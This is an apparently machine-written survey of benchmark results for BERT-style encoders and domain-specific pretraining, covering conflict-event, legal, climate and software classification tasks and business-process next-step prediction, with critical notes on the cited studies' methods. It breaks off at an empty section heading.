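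2. **Distillation.** They trained the pruned model on 500 billion tokens to reproduce the large model's probabilities for the hidden words.

For each hidden token, the second step minimises

Σ p(w) · log(p(w)/q(w)),

where p(w) is the large model's probability for the word w, q(w) is the small model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In "The ____ postponed the hearing", ordinary masked training only rewards the original word, say "judge". The large model's probabilities also show that "court" would fit well and "banana" would not.

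| 380M encoder | GLUE | BEIR (search) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% masking, from scratch | 90.2 | 46.0 |
| 15% masking, pruned and distilled | 90.8 | 46.0 |
| 50% masking, from scratch | 89.6 | 47.2 |
| 50% masking, pruned and distilled | 89.6 | 46.5 |

At 15% masking, the gain of 0.6 points closed more than a third of the gap to the 1.3B model. At 50%, the method didn't improve classification and made search worse, perhaps because even a large model's predictions are vague when half the text is missing. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of pruning from that of distillation, and the method requires training the large model first.

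The final UltraBERT models combine these findings. Four fifths of their training sequences have 5% of tokens masked, and one fifth have 50%. Each ratio has its own output layer, and distillation applies only to the 5% group. The 150M version scores 89.5 on GLUE and 45.2 on BEIR. The plain encoder with 6% masking also reached 89.5 on GLUE, so at this size the more complex recipe mainly improves search. It also needs less text, 2 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion, not counting the training of the large model.

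### GLUE scores from BERT to UltraBERT

UltraBERT has the highest GLUE average in each size group of its developers' main table, but that table omits DeBERTaV3 because DeBERTaV3 performed poorly at search. The table below adds DeBERTaV3's scores from Warner and colleagues. It also includes the MosaicBERT, NomicBERT and GTE-en-MLM families, which came from earlier attempts to modernise BERT, and the LFM2.5-Encoder family, from the company Liquid AI.

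| | Year | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 84.7 (110M) | 85.2 (334M) |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 86.4 (125M) | 88.9 (355M) |
| DeBERTaV3 | 2021 | 88.1 (183M) | 91.4 (434M) |
| MosaicBERT | 2023 | 85.4 (137M) | |
| NomicBERT | 2024 | 84.0 (137M) | |
| GTE-en-MLM | 2024 | 85.6 (137M) | 87.6 (434M) |
| ModernBERT | 2024 | 88.4 (149M) | 90.4 (395M) |
| NeoBERT | 2025 | | 89.0 (250M) |
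| Ettin | 2025 | 88.9 (150M) | 90.8 (400M) |
| LFM2.5-Encoder | 2026 | 88.2 (230M) | 89.2 (355M) |
| UltraBERT | 2026 | 89.5 (152M) | 91.0 (380M) |

The best score among the larger models rose by 6.2 points from 2018 to 2021 and has not risen since. Release dates also predict scores poorly within the table. MosaicBERT, NomicBERT and GTE-en-MLM all score below the RoBERTa in the same size group, which is four or five years older.

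Small differences in this table mean little, because different teams fine-tuned the models. For example, BERT-large scores 84.1 instead of 85.2 in the paper by He and colleagues, and 70.4 instead of 83.8 on RTE, a small entailment task. The recent scores are more comparable. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the 150M Ettin encoder themselves and got 88.8, close to the published 88.9.

UltraBERT beats DeBERTaV3 by 1.4 points at the smaller size and loses by 0.4 at the larger one. Both results depend on a few tasks. DeBERTaV3-base's score of 88.1 comes from *BiLoRA* (Qiang, Zhang and Xie, 2024), which copied it from earlier work as a baseline for its own fine-tuning method. That method leaves the pretrained parameters unchanged and trains about 300,000 additional ones, using separate parts of the training data for different parameters to reduce overfitting. DeBERTaV3-base reached 89.4 with this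 method.

| | GLUE average | Without CoLA | Four largest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-base, ordinary fine-tuning | 88.1 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| DeBERTaV3-base, BiLoRA | 89.4 | 92.1 | 93.2 |
| UltraBERT, 150M | 89.5 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 91.4 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
| UltraBERT, 380M | 91.0 | 93.8 | 93.9 |

The last column averages MNLI, QQP, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and SST-2, which have by far the most training examples. On these, the two smaller models score almost the same, and DeBERTaV3-large leads the larger UltraBERT by half a point. UltraBERT's lead at the smaller size comes from two small tasks, RTE and MRPC. Its developers trained it on MNLI before training it on these tasks, and it is not clear whether DeBERTaV3-base was also trained on MNLI first. Qiang and colleagues report that RoBERTa-large scores 89.5 on RTE with this extra training and 87.4 without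 it.

At the larger size, DeBERTaV3's lead in the overall average comes from CoLA, where it scores 75.3 and UltraBERT scores 71.2. The better fine-tuning method raised RoBERTa-base from 86.4 to 87.9 and might also help UltraBERT, so the tie at the smaller size isn't quite a fair comparison either. Still, these scores give no good reason to think that UltraBERT, from 2026, classifies better than DeBERTaV3, from 2021.

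In an appendix, Park and colleagues compare the two families on a broader set of tasks: GLUE, SQuAD 2.0, two named-entity tasks and RewardBench, which tests whether a model can choose the better of two AI answers. The newer model, UltraBERT, averages slightly higher, with 75.4 against 74.2 at the smaller size and 78.5 against 78.1 at the larger one. It is far better at search, averaging 45.3 against 20.7 and 48.7 against 25.8, which matters to a developer who wants one model for classification and search.

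### Finding and sorting names

Named-entity recognition is also classification, but the model labels words instead of whole texts. Park and colleagues used two difficult datasets, MultiCoNER v2, which has short sentences without capital letters and 33 kinds of name, and Few-NERD, which has 66 kinds. They fine-tuned all the models below themselves and searched for the best settings in the same way for each, so these scores are more comparable than the GLUE averages. Scores are out of 100 and are macro-F1 for MultiCoNER and F1 over all names together for Few-NERD.

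| | Year | MultiCoNER v2 | Few-NERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2018 | 57.7 | 67.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2019 | 62.3 | 68.1 |
| GTE-en-MLM, large | 2024 | 63.0 | 67.1 |
| ModernBERT-large | 2024 | 60.9 | 67.6 |
| NeoBERT | 2025 | 57.4 | 66.4 |
| Ettin, 400M | 2025 | 62.3 | 67.8 |
| LFM2.5-Encoder, 355M | 2026 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| UltraBERT, 380M | 2026 | 63.5 | 68.3 |

RoBERTa-large beats ModernBERT-large on both tasks, by 1.4 and 0.5 points, although it is five years older and scores 1.5 points lower on GLUE. BERT-large also beats ModernBERT-large on Few-NERD, by 0.2 points, although it scores 5.2 points lower on GLUE. UltraBERT comes first on both tasks, but its lead over RoBERTa-large on Few-NERD is only 0.2 points, which could easily be random variation between training seeds.

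The smaller models also rank differently on MultiCoNER than on GLUE. NomicBERT has the lowest GLUE average among them but the highest MultiCoNER score, 60.1, compared with 57.9 for UltraBERT and 57.4 for ModernBERT. This may be partly because NomicBERT reuses BERT's tokenizer, which in its most common version ignores capital letters, and MultiCoNER's text has no capitals. On Few-NERD, NomicBERT scores 66.9, slightly below the smaller UltraBERT's 67.4.

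## Pretraining on text from the field: conflict events, law and climate

The encoders compared so far learned mostly from general text such as web pages, books and Wikipedia. A developer who sorts reports of armed attacks or court opinions may also find a model pretrained on text from the same field. Such a model is often older and smaller than the best general model.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compared a specialised model with a general one on reports of terrorist attacks. ConfliBERT, the specialised model, dates from 2022 and has 110 million parameters. It classified 79.3% of the attacks correctly. ModernBERT-base, the general model, dates from 2024 and has 149 million parameters. It classified 75.5% correctly, and a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters classified 72.4% correctly.

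### ConfliBERT's training text

Hu, Hosseini and colleagues (*ConfliBERT*, 2022) kept the design of BERT-base but changed the pretraining text. They collected 33.7 gigabytes of English text (about 7 billion words) on war, diplomacy and political violence. Most of it was news from agencies around the world, and the rest came from Wikipedia and the records of governments, the United Nations and aid organisations.

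Meher puts this collection at 33 million tokens, which is too low by a factor of more than 200. The mistake matters because Meher argues that general models have largely caught up, since ModernBERT's 2 trillion training tokens must include plenty of conflict reporting. They probably do, but ConfliBERT learned from about twice as many words as the original BERT, nearly all of them on related subjects, so it was much more than a small supplement to BERT.

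Hu and colleagues made two kinds of ConfliBERT. For the first, they continued pretraining BERT on the new text. For the second, they started from scratch with random parameters and a new vocabulary. The new vocabulary keeps "separatists" whole, whereas BERT's splits it into four pieces (se-par-ati-sts). Training from scratch took about eight days on four graphics processors.

They compared these models with BERT on 18 tasks, using ten random seeds for each. One of the from-scratch models beat BERT on every task, though often by a small margin. Pretraining on conflict text helped most when there were few labels. On a small sample of terrorist attacks with 2,825 training examples, that model had a macro-F1 of 83.8 and BERT had 83.6. When they cut the training set to 88 examples, the scores were about 69 and 55.

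### Nine kinds of attack

Meher used the full Global Terrorism Database, a University of Maryland record of more than 200,000 incidents since 1970. Each incident can involve one or more of nine kinds of attack. The classifier decides whether each kind applies, and an incident counts towards accuracy only if all nine decisions are right. Meher fine-tuned ModernBERT on the 170,623 incidents before 2017 and tested it on the 37,709 from 2017 onwards, but took ConfliBERT's scores from earlier published work.

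| F1 by kind of attack | Number in test set | ConfliBERT | ModernBERT | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 14,578 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Armed assault | 10,365 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Unknown | 4,328 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Attack on a facility | 4,176 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Kidnapping | 3,523 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Assassination | 2,990 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Unarmed assault | 309 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
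| Barricade with hostages | 233 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Hijacking | 154 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Average (macro-F1) | | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

ConfliBERT and ModernBERT score almost the same on the five most common kinds of event. The three rarest kinds make up 1.7% of the labels but account for about 85% of the gap in macro-F1. For example, ConfliBERT found 98 of the 154 hijackings and ModernBERT found 40.

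Assassinations are an exception, because they are fairly common and ConfliBERT still leads by 0.13. ModernBERT mistook about twice as many assassinations for armed assaults as ConfliBERT did. Reports of both tend to describe gunmen opening fire, and the distinction depends on who the victim was.

Meher's conclusion that the gap lies almost entirely in rare events is broadly true of F1, but can't be true of accuracy. The accuracy gap of 3.9 points amounts to about 1,460 incidents, and ConfliBERT found only 191 more attacks of the three rarest kinds than ModernBERT did. False alarms contributed more to the accuracy gap. Judging by the published precision, ModernBERT assigned about 8,000 wrong labels and ConfliBERT about 5,300. Many of the extra wrong labels were for armed assault, where a difference of 0.02 in F1 corresponds to more than a thousand false alarms. A researcher who counts only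 common attacks would therefore still see a difference between the models.

Which model comes second also depends on the measure. ModernBERT is three points ahead of the Llama on accuracy, but the Llama has the higher macro-F1 because it is better at all three rare kinds.

### A faulty comparison of rankings

Meher also reports AUC and bases some of the paper's strongest conclusions on it. For hijackings, for example, AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hijacking a higher score than a randomly chosen incident that is not a hijacking. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC is useful for rare categories because it measures how well a model ranks incidents, whatever threshold it uses for the final decision. ConfliBERT has the higher AUC for all nine kinds of attack, by 0.15 on average.

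This comparison looks unsound. AUC should be calculated from the model's probabilities. If someone calculates it from the final yes-or-no labels instead, many pairs tie, each tie counts as half, and the result is

AUC = (r + 1 − f)/2,

where r is the share of hijackings the model finds and f is the share of other incidents it wrongly flags. For rare attacks f is close to zero. ModernBERT found 26% of hijackings, so the formula gives (0.26 + 1)/2, or 0.63. Meher reports exactly that figure.

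| | ModernBERT, from labels | ModernBERT, reported | ConfliBERT, from labels | ConfliBERT, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Barricade with hostages | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Unarmed assault | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

ModernBERT's AUC figures match the formula, but ConfliBERT's do not. The most likely explanation is that ModernBERT's were calculated from labels and ConfliBERT's from probabilities. If so, the two sets of figures measure different things, and ModernBERT's don't show how well it ranks rare attacks. Meher has released the model, so anyone with the data could recalculate the AUC. Until someone does, the F1 scores are better evidence.

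### What else could explain the gap

The published ConfliBERT classifier had higher F1 scores on rare attacks than Meher's ModernBERT classifier, but this doesn't establish that pretraining on conflict text was the reason.

One doubt concerns the training loss. To stop ModernBERT from ignoring rare attacks, Meher gave them extra weight. Missing a hijacking during training was supposed to cost about 278 times as much as raising a false alarm. If a report has probability p of describing a hijacking and the weight is w, the loss is lowest when the model's output is

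wp / (wp + 1 − p).

This exceeds the decision threshold of 0.5 whenever p is greater than 1/(w + 1). For hijackings, that is 0.36%, which is also their share of the training set. A classifier that had learned this rule would flag every report that was more likely than average to describe a hijacking. It would find most hijackings and raise a great many false alarms.

ModernBERT did the opposite. Its F1 of 0.37 implies that it flagged only about 60 incidents as hijackings, 40 of them correctly. The weighting may not have taken effect in the run that produced the scores, since Meher lists a weighted loss among the untried improvements. Or the model may have become overconfident on the training incidents, so that the weights no longer affected its predictions on new ones.

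The fixed threshold of 0.5 is a related problem. A model trained on 170,623 incidents, of which 613 were hijackings, may give a real hijacking a probability of 0.3, which is high compared with other incidents but too low for the model to label it a hijacking. Meher could have used some of the incidents before 2017 to choose a lower threshold for each rare kind of attack, which might have recovered many of the missed attacks. However, Hu and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.5 for tasks with several labels. If the later ConfliBERT classifier did too, the threshold alone doesn't explain why it found more attacks.

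The two models may also not have been fine-tuned equally well. Meher trained ModernBERT once, with one learning rate, for five passes through the data. Antoun and colleagues found ModernBERT harder to fine-tune than older encoders and sensitive to the learning rate, so trying several rates might have helped. The choice of test incidents adds little uncertainty, since the standard error of the accuracy gap is at most about 0.3 points. Variation between random seeds could be larger for the rare kinds of incident, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 98 and 40 hijackings on its own.

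The Llama's score on hijackings is another reason to suspect ModernBERT's fine-tuning. The Llama had general pretraining before its training on conflict events, and it still scored 0.63. A general model can evidently learn to recognise hijackings from labelled examples, although the Llama is more than fifty times the size of ModernBERT.

Meher's explanation is that pretraining on conflict text makes up for a shortage of labels. The result with 88 training examples supports this idea. But Meher's training set has 613 examples of the rarest kind of attack and over 900 of the next two, and in the earlier experiment the original BERT nearly matched ConfliBERT with 2,825 examples across all nine kinds. That experiment used an easier selection of incidents, with longer descriptions and only one label each. Even so, its results would suggest a smaller gap on hijackings than 0.33.

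Fine-tuning the original BERT on the full database, with the same settings as ConfliBERT, would show how much the conflict text contributes. The comparison with ModernBERT does not isolate that contribution, because the models also differ in design, masking ratio, vocabulary and fine-tuning. A researcher who only wants a classifier of terrorist attacks hardly needs to know this. ConfliBERT is free to download, and Meher agrees that there is no reason to avoid it when it suits the task.

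### Prompted models on the same attacks

Meher also prompted six larger models to classify 2,000 of the test incidents. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 both have newer versions, so their scores are weak evidence of the best results prompting can achieve now.

| | Parameters | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT, fine-tuned | 110 million | 79.7% | 0.708 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 149 million | 75.8% | 0.580 |
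| Llama, fine-tuned | 8 billion | 72.9% | 0.610 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | undisclosed | 65.9% | 0.602 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | undisclosed | 61.0% | 0.526 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted | about 685 billion | 56.5% | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5, prompted | 14 billion | 51.9% | 0.371 |
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 8 billion | 31.3% | 0.214 |
| Gemma 2, prompted | 9 billion | 31.1% | 0.215 |

The two Llamas have the same number of parameters, but the fine-tuned one scored more than 40 points higher. Labelled examples mattered much more than size in this test.

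Meher calls the prompting zero-shot, but the prompt in the paper's appendix contains five solved examples. It also requires the probabilities to add up to 1, although an incident can belong to several kinds. One example assigns a hotel siege probabilities of 0.3 for bombing, 0.3 for armed assault and 0.4 for a barricade. If the threshold of 0.5 applied to these answers too, the incident would get no label.

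A large part of the prompted models' deficit comes from the category "Unknown". The database's staff use it when they can't tell from a report how an attack happened, and a model needs examples to learn when they apply it. None of the five solved examples has this label. Gemini's F1 on the category was 0.07, while ModernBERT's was 0.61. About one incident in nine is labeled "Unknown", so the category probably accounts for more than half of the ten-point difference in accuracy between the two models. On bombings, both models scored 0.95.

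Gemini scored highest of the nine models on hijackings and barricades. But the sample contained only 8 hijackings and 12 barricades, so one or two incidents could have changed the ranking.

### How much further pretraining adds to ModernBERT

Three other studies from 2026 continued ModernBERT's pretraining on text from a particular field. This isolates the effect of the text better than a comparison with ConfliBERT does, because the model's design stays the same.

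*Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (Stammbach, 2026) pretrained models on 8.3 million American court opinions, or about 13 billion words, and tested them on four tasks. Two involve finding relevant passages. A third is sorting Supreme Court opinions into 14 areas, such as criminal procedure. The fourth, CaseHOLD, is choosing which of several statements gives the legal rule that a cited case established.

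In *Climate-ModernBERT*, Yu, Raj and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 6.4 billion tokens of climate text from research papers, news, web pages and synthetic articles. They tested the models on nine tasks, most of them about company reports. One task is to decide whether a paragraph presents climate change as a risk, an opportunity or neither.

Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, worked with the text that programmers write alongside their code, such as bug reports and questions on Stack Overflow. Of their 20 tasks, 19 are classification tasks, such as recognising bug reports and rude comments.

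| | ModernBERT | After further pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court opinions, base | 65.3 | 67.5 | 2.2 |
| Supreme Court opinions, large | 68.6 | 69.3 | 0.7 |
| CaseHOLD, base | 74.8 | 76.1 | 1.3 |
| CaseHOLD, large | 76.9 | 78.6 | 1.7 |
| Nine climate tasks, base | 73.5 | 76.3 | 2.8 |
| Twenty software tasks, base | 70.9 | 73.5 | 2.5 |
| Twenty software tasks, large | 72.4 | 69.0 | −3.4 |

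Pretraining on text from the field usually helped, but by one to three points, much less than on rare attacks. The legal gains are the most reliable, because Stammbach averaged scores over five seeds and three of the four gains are statistically significant. The exception is the large model's gain on Supreme Court opinions, where its scores varied a lot between seeds.

The climate gain of 2.8 points is probably an overestimate, because 76.3 is the best score among the 21 adapted models that Yu and colleagues evaluated. More than half of the gain also comes from a single task, identifying the effects of extreme weather in old newspaper articles. The score on that task rose from 20.4 to 33.7, but it varied by about five points between seeds. Models trained in the ordinary way on one or more of the sources averaged between 74.1 and 74.7, a gain of about one point.

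The software results are the least certain, because each comes from one seed. Peña and Herbold tested 16 models, including much older and larger ones, and extra pretraining raised their scores by 1.9 points on average. Most of that gain came from three models that had started with unusually low scores, and the other 13 gained 0.5 points on average. RoBERTa-large started lowest, at 57.4, while the smaller RoBERTa-base scored 71.1, probably because some of RoBERTa-large's fine-tuning runs had failed. Its gain of 9.4 points may come from fewer failed runs after the extra pretraining, not from any knowledge of software.

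### Older specialised models against newer general ones

A developer without time for further pretraining may still have to choose between an old specialised model and a new general one. The performance gap between the two is smaller in law and climate research than in the comparison on terrorist attacks.

The best of the older legal models scored 65.9 on Supreme Court opinions and 75.4 on CaseHOLD, compared with 65.3 and 74.8 for plain ModernBERT-base. The differences are small, and the one on Supreme Court opinions is within the margin of error. Stammbach says ModernBERT was trained on roughly 500 times as much text as the original BERT, but this did not give it an advantage over models trained specifically on legal text.

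Yu and colleagues report that ClimateBERT, a specialised encoder from 2021, averaged 72.1 on nine climate tasks, though the scores they list average 71.3. Plain ModernBERT averaged 73.5. Its higher average comes mainly from the extreme-weather task, where ClimateBERT scored only 3.3. On the other eight tasks, both models averaged about 80. ClimateBERT scored higher on five of the nine tasks, including recognising climate commitments (70.9 to 65.9).

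ClimateBERT also stayed ahead of the best adapted ModernBERT on three tasks. These leads call for some caution because six of ClimateBERT's nine scores do not vary between seeds, which is odd for separate fine-tuning runs.

The ModernBERT in this comparison was an intermediate version, saved before the last stage of its training. Yu and colleagues started from it because it adapts more easily to new text. The version most people download scored slightly lower, at 72.7.

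On the software tasks, age and size predicted scores poorly even among general models. Before any extra pretraining, the largest GPT-2, a 2019 decoder with 1.6 billion parameters, scored highest at 75.5. Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters, scored 74.6. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, scored 73.4 and beat ModernBERT-large. These gaps are small for single runs, and the settings may have suited decoders better than large encoders.

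### Text from the field compared with size and length

In the legal study, replacing ModernBERT-base with ModernBERT-large, which has more than twice as many parameters, added 3.3 points on Supreme Court opinions and 2.1 on CaseHOLD. Pretraining the base model on court opinions added 2.2 and 1.3 points. The larger general model was slightly better than the smaller specialised one, and the model that was both large and specialised was best.

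Giving the models more of each opinion helped even more. Supreme Court opinions are long, and the training examples fill nearly all of the 8,192 tokens that ModernBERT accepts. Stammbach also fine-tuned the models with BERT's limit of 512 tokens.

| Supreme Court opinions | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 56.8 | 65.3 | 8.5 |
| Base, with further pretraining | 61.5 | 67.5 | 6.0 |
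| ModernBERT-large | 63.0 | 68.6 | 5.6 |
| Large, with further pretraining | 67.0 | 69.3 | 2.3 |

The plain base model given long texts beat the specialised base model given short ones by almost four points. ModernBERT's longer input limit was an advantage here.

Domain pretraining also helped more when the model read less of each document. It added 4.7 points to the base model at 512 tokens but only 2.2 at 8,192. For the large model, the gain shrank from 4.0 to 0.7. A model pretrained on court opinions may be able to identify the subject from a few opening phrases, while a general model needs the later text that states it. Similarly, the model specialised for conflict reports gained most when few labelled reports were available.

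### Continuing an existing model or starting from scratch

Pretraining from scratch gives a developer a vocabulary made for the field, but it discards what the original model learned. Whether this is worthwhile seems to depend on how much that model had learned.

| | Text behind the original model | Text from the field | Result of starting from scratch, compared with continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
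| Conflict, 2022 | 3.3 billion words | 7 billion words | Better on 13 of 18 tasks, usually by a little |
| Law, 2026 | 2 trillion tokens | 13 billion words | Worse by 4.1 points on Supreme Court opinions and 1.2 on CaseHOLD |

Hu and colleagues lost little by replacing BERT's training text, because their collection was larger. Stammbach replaced ModernBERT's training text with a collection less than a hundredth the size of the original. The resulting base model scored 63.4 on Supreme Court opinions, below plain ModernBERT, and only tied with it on CaseHOLD. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that encoders keep improving as classifiers until they have trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, an amount of text that few fields have.

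A specialized vocabulary also helps less than it used to. ModernBERT's ordinary tokenizer needs only 1.9% more tokens for the Supreme Court opinions than a tokenizer made for legal text. But the models trained from scratch won some tests of finding relevant passages, where matching exact legal terms probably matters more.

In the software study, the models trained from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens scored 9.4 points below the original models on average. This gap overstates the disadvantage of training from scratch, because Peña and Herbold used a maximum learning rate of 0.00001 for all their pretraining, which is sensible for adjusting a finished model but very low for a new one. Hu and colleagues used a rate fifty times higher for ConfliBERT. Two of the large encoders trained from scratch scored only about 21, so they had hardly learned anything. With more text, a small model trained from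 scratch could do about as well as one built on the original. RoBERTa-base reached 73.3 after training from scratch on 11.7 billion tokens, compared with 73.5 when the team continued pretraining the original model on the same amount.

### Which text helps

The gains should be larger when the pretraining text resembles the texts to be classified. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) tested this in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, using models of BERT's design and seven small text collections, including film reviews, tweets, news and medical abstracts. They continued BERT's pretraining on each collection and measured the effect on nine classification tasks, most of which did not match the collection.

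Their simplest measure of similarity is the share of the task's word sequences that also occur in the pretraining text,

coverage = |T ∩ C| / |T|,

where T is the set of distinct short word sequences in the task's texts and C is the set in the pretraining collection. If the complaints a developer wants to sort contain 10,000 different sequences and 6,000 of them occur in the collection, coverage is 0.6. The rank correlation between coverage and improvement was about 0.74, on a scale where 1 means that the two always rise together. Continued pretraining on a poorly matched collection sometimes made the model worse. A developer can calculate coverage in a few minutes, before paying for any pretraining.

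The same experiments included models trained from scratch on a single collection of texts. When the collection matched the task, these models usually did about as well as BERT, although they were trained on 1.8 million to 100 million words and BERT on 3.3 billion. However, the collections were the unlabelled texts from the classification datasets, excluding the test texts, so the match was closer than most developers could achieve. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni also froze the models and trained simple classifiers on top with 100 to 1,000 labels. Full fine-tuning with many labels would probably reduce the differences between the models.

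The climate study is less clear about which text to use. After the final stage of training, a model trained on 1.3 billion tokens of research papers, reports and news and one trained on 5 billion tokens of web pages both averaged 74.4. Partway through training, the first had averaged 75.3 and the second 73.2, which suggested that relevance matters more than quantity.

Pretraining on program code also does not necessarily help a model classify text about software, such as bug reports and programmers' questions. Developers trained CodeBERT and StarCoder2 largely on code. CodeBERT scored 71.4 on the software tasks, barely above the 71.1 of the similar-sized RoBERTa-base, and StarCoder2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 68.0. Peña and Herbold masked the code blocks in their own training text so that their models would learn from the language around the code.

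### Mixing in the field's text from the start

All these projects added the field's text after general pretraining or used it alone. In March 2026, one team reported on mixing specialized text into general pretraining from the start. The team pretrained decoders with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% came from one of three specialized collections (chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs). Each collection had about 300 million tokens, so the team repeated its text many times. The team then trained each model further on the specialized text alone.

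The comparison models were trained only on general text in the first stage and had the same further training in the second. On mathematical proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with the mixed text did better than the 3-billion-parameter comparison model. On music, it closed 81% of the gap between the two sizes. It closed only 23% on chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text and benefited least.

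These figures measure loss on unseen text from the same collection. The "fine-tuning" in this study was also next-token prediction, without labelled categories. Mixing lowered the loss by 0.8% to 2.0% compared with a general model of the same size. It also raised scores on multiple-choice questions by up to 6 points in mathematics and 4 in music theory. None of the tests involved sorting texts into categories.

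Mixing also requires pretraining a model from scratch. The team argues that heavy use justifies the extra training cost, because a model with 1 billion parameters costs less to run than one with 3 billion. The team estimates that the savings cover that cost after about a trillion tokens of use. At 350 tokens per report, that is almost 3 billion reports, more than ten thousand times the number in the Global Terrorism Database.

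## Business process logs: GPT-2 against Qwen-3

*David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) tests pretrained language models on sequences of business steps. The benefit of pretraining on text is much less obvious for these sequences than for the ordinary text used in the earlier comparisons.

A bank's software logs each step in processing a loan application. Each application is a case, and its steps form a sequence such as "submit, check income, request documents". In next activity prediction, a model receives the steps so far and predicts the next one from a fixed list. *Learning from the Data to Predict the Process* (Pfeiffer, Abb and colleagues, 2025) describes this as ordinary classification, with one category for each type of step. A manager can use the predictions to intervene before a delay or a breach of the rules.

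### The most frequent successor

The simplest method that Weytjens and Weber tested only counts. For each type of step, it finds the step that most often came next in the training data, and it always predicts that one:

prediction = the step a with the highest P(a | current step).

Suppose a log contains 100 "submit" steps, 80 followed by "approve" and 20 by "reject". The rule predicts "approve" after every "submit" and is right 80% of the time. A network with billions of parameters can't do better if the current step is its only input, because all 100 inputs are identical.

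The earlier history may tell them apart. Suppose 25 of the 100 applications had gone through "return for correction" just before "submit".

| Step before "submit" | Approved | Rejected | Best prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return for correction | 10 | 15 | Reject | 15 |
| Any other step | 70 | 5 | Approve | 70 |

A model that looks one step further back can get 85% right. That is the new ceiling, unless still earlier steps or other data, such as the size of the loan, carry more information. For any kind of history h, the highest possible accuracy is

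Σ P(h) · max P(a | h),

where the sum runs over all histories and the maximum is the probability of the likeliest next step.

Conditional entropy measures how much uncertainty about the next step remains once the history is known:

H = −Σ P(h) Σ P(a | h) log₂ P(a | h).

In the toy log, the entropy is 0.72 bits given the current step alone and 0.51 bits given the current step and the one before it. An entropy of zero means that perfect prediction is possible, while a higher value gives only a range for the best possible accuracy. In BPI19, a log of purchase orders with 41 types of step, the entropy given all earlier steps is 0.75 bits, so the best possible accuracy from those steps is between 63% and 93%.

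Models do run into such ceilings. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Simple Agents*, generated sequences by stringing together "AAB" and "BBA" at random. The first letter of each block is a coin toss and the other two follow from it, so the best possible accuracy is (50 + 100 + 100)/3, or 83.3%. A counting model that looked back four steps scored 83.3%. With the same four steps, a transformer scored 83.1% and an LSTM 83.0%. (An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward.)

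### Pretraining, size and age on seven logs

Weytjens and Weber compared the counting rule with four families of networks.

| | Parameters | Pretrained on text | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent successor | none | no | 1–2 seconds |
| LSTMs | 40,000 to 1.1 million | no | 0.5–11 minutes |
| Transformers trained from scratch | 0.1 to 85 million | no | 0.6–15 minutes |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 39 to 774 million | yes | 2–56 minutes |
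| Qwen-3 (2025) | 0.6 to 4 billion | yes | 4–281 minutes |

To isolate the effect of pretraining, the study paired two GPT-2 models with untrained transformers that had the same number of layers and the same vector length. It lists GPT-2-small at 124 million parameters and its partner at 85 million, but the difference is almost exactly the number of parameters used for GPT-2's original vocabulary, which was removed, so the two were about equally large in practice. The pretrained models had no consistent advantage in accuracy or macro-F1, and the differences varied in size and direction from log to log.

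Small and large models within each of these families also scored about the same. The smallest transformers trained from scratch did better on both measures than the fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen-3 models, which were hundreds to tens of thousands of times larger.

Distillation, which helped small encoders such as MiniLM, did not help here. For each log, Weytjens and Weber used the best fine-tuned GPT-2 or Qwen-3 as the teacher. The students' average scores were mostly lower than those of identical models trained on the log alone. This is unsurprising, since the teachers were no better than small models.

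The newer Qwen-3 was slightly ahead of GPT-2 on two logs and behind on three.

| | Types of step | Entropy given all earlier steps | Qwen-3 against GPT-2 of similar size | Pretrained models against the counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPI12 (loans) | 37 | 0.40 bits | slightly better | better |
| BPI15 (building permits) | 324 | 0.25 bits | slightly better | no better |
| BPI17 (loans) | 63 | 0.32 bits | unclear | better |
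| BPI19 (purchase orders) | 41 | 0.75 bits | unclear | no better |
| BPI20 (prepaid travel) | 30 | 0.47 bits | worse | no better |
| BPI20 (travel permits) | 52 | 0.58 bits | worse | no better |
| BPI20 (payment requests) | 18 | 0.49 bits | worse | no better |

The last column is the most striking because the networks had more information than the counting rule. The rule received only the current step, while the networks received all earlier steps, the time elapsed, the employee or system responsible and, on the loan logs, the amount of money.

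The pretrained models had higher accuracy than the LSTMs overall, but the LSTMs generally had higher macro-F1. The pretrained models had a significantly higher macro-F1 only on BPI12.

### Accuracy in two related studies

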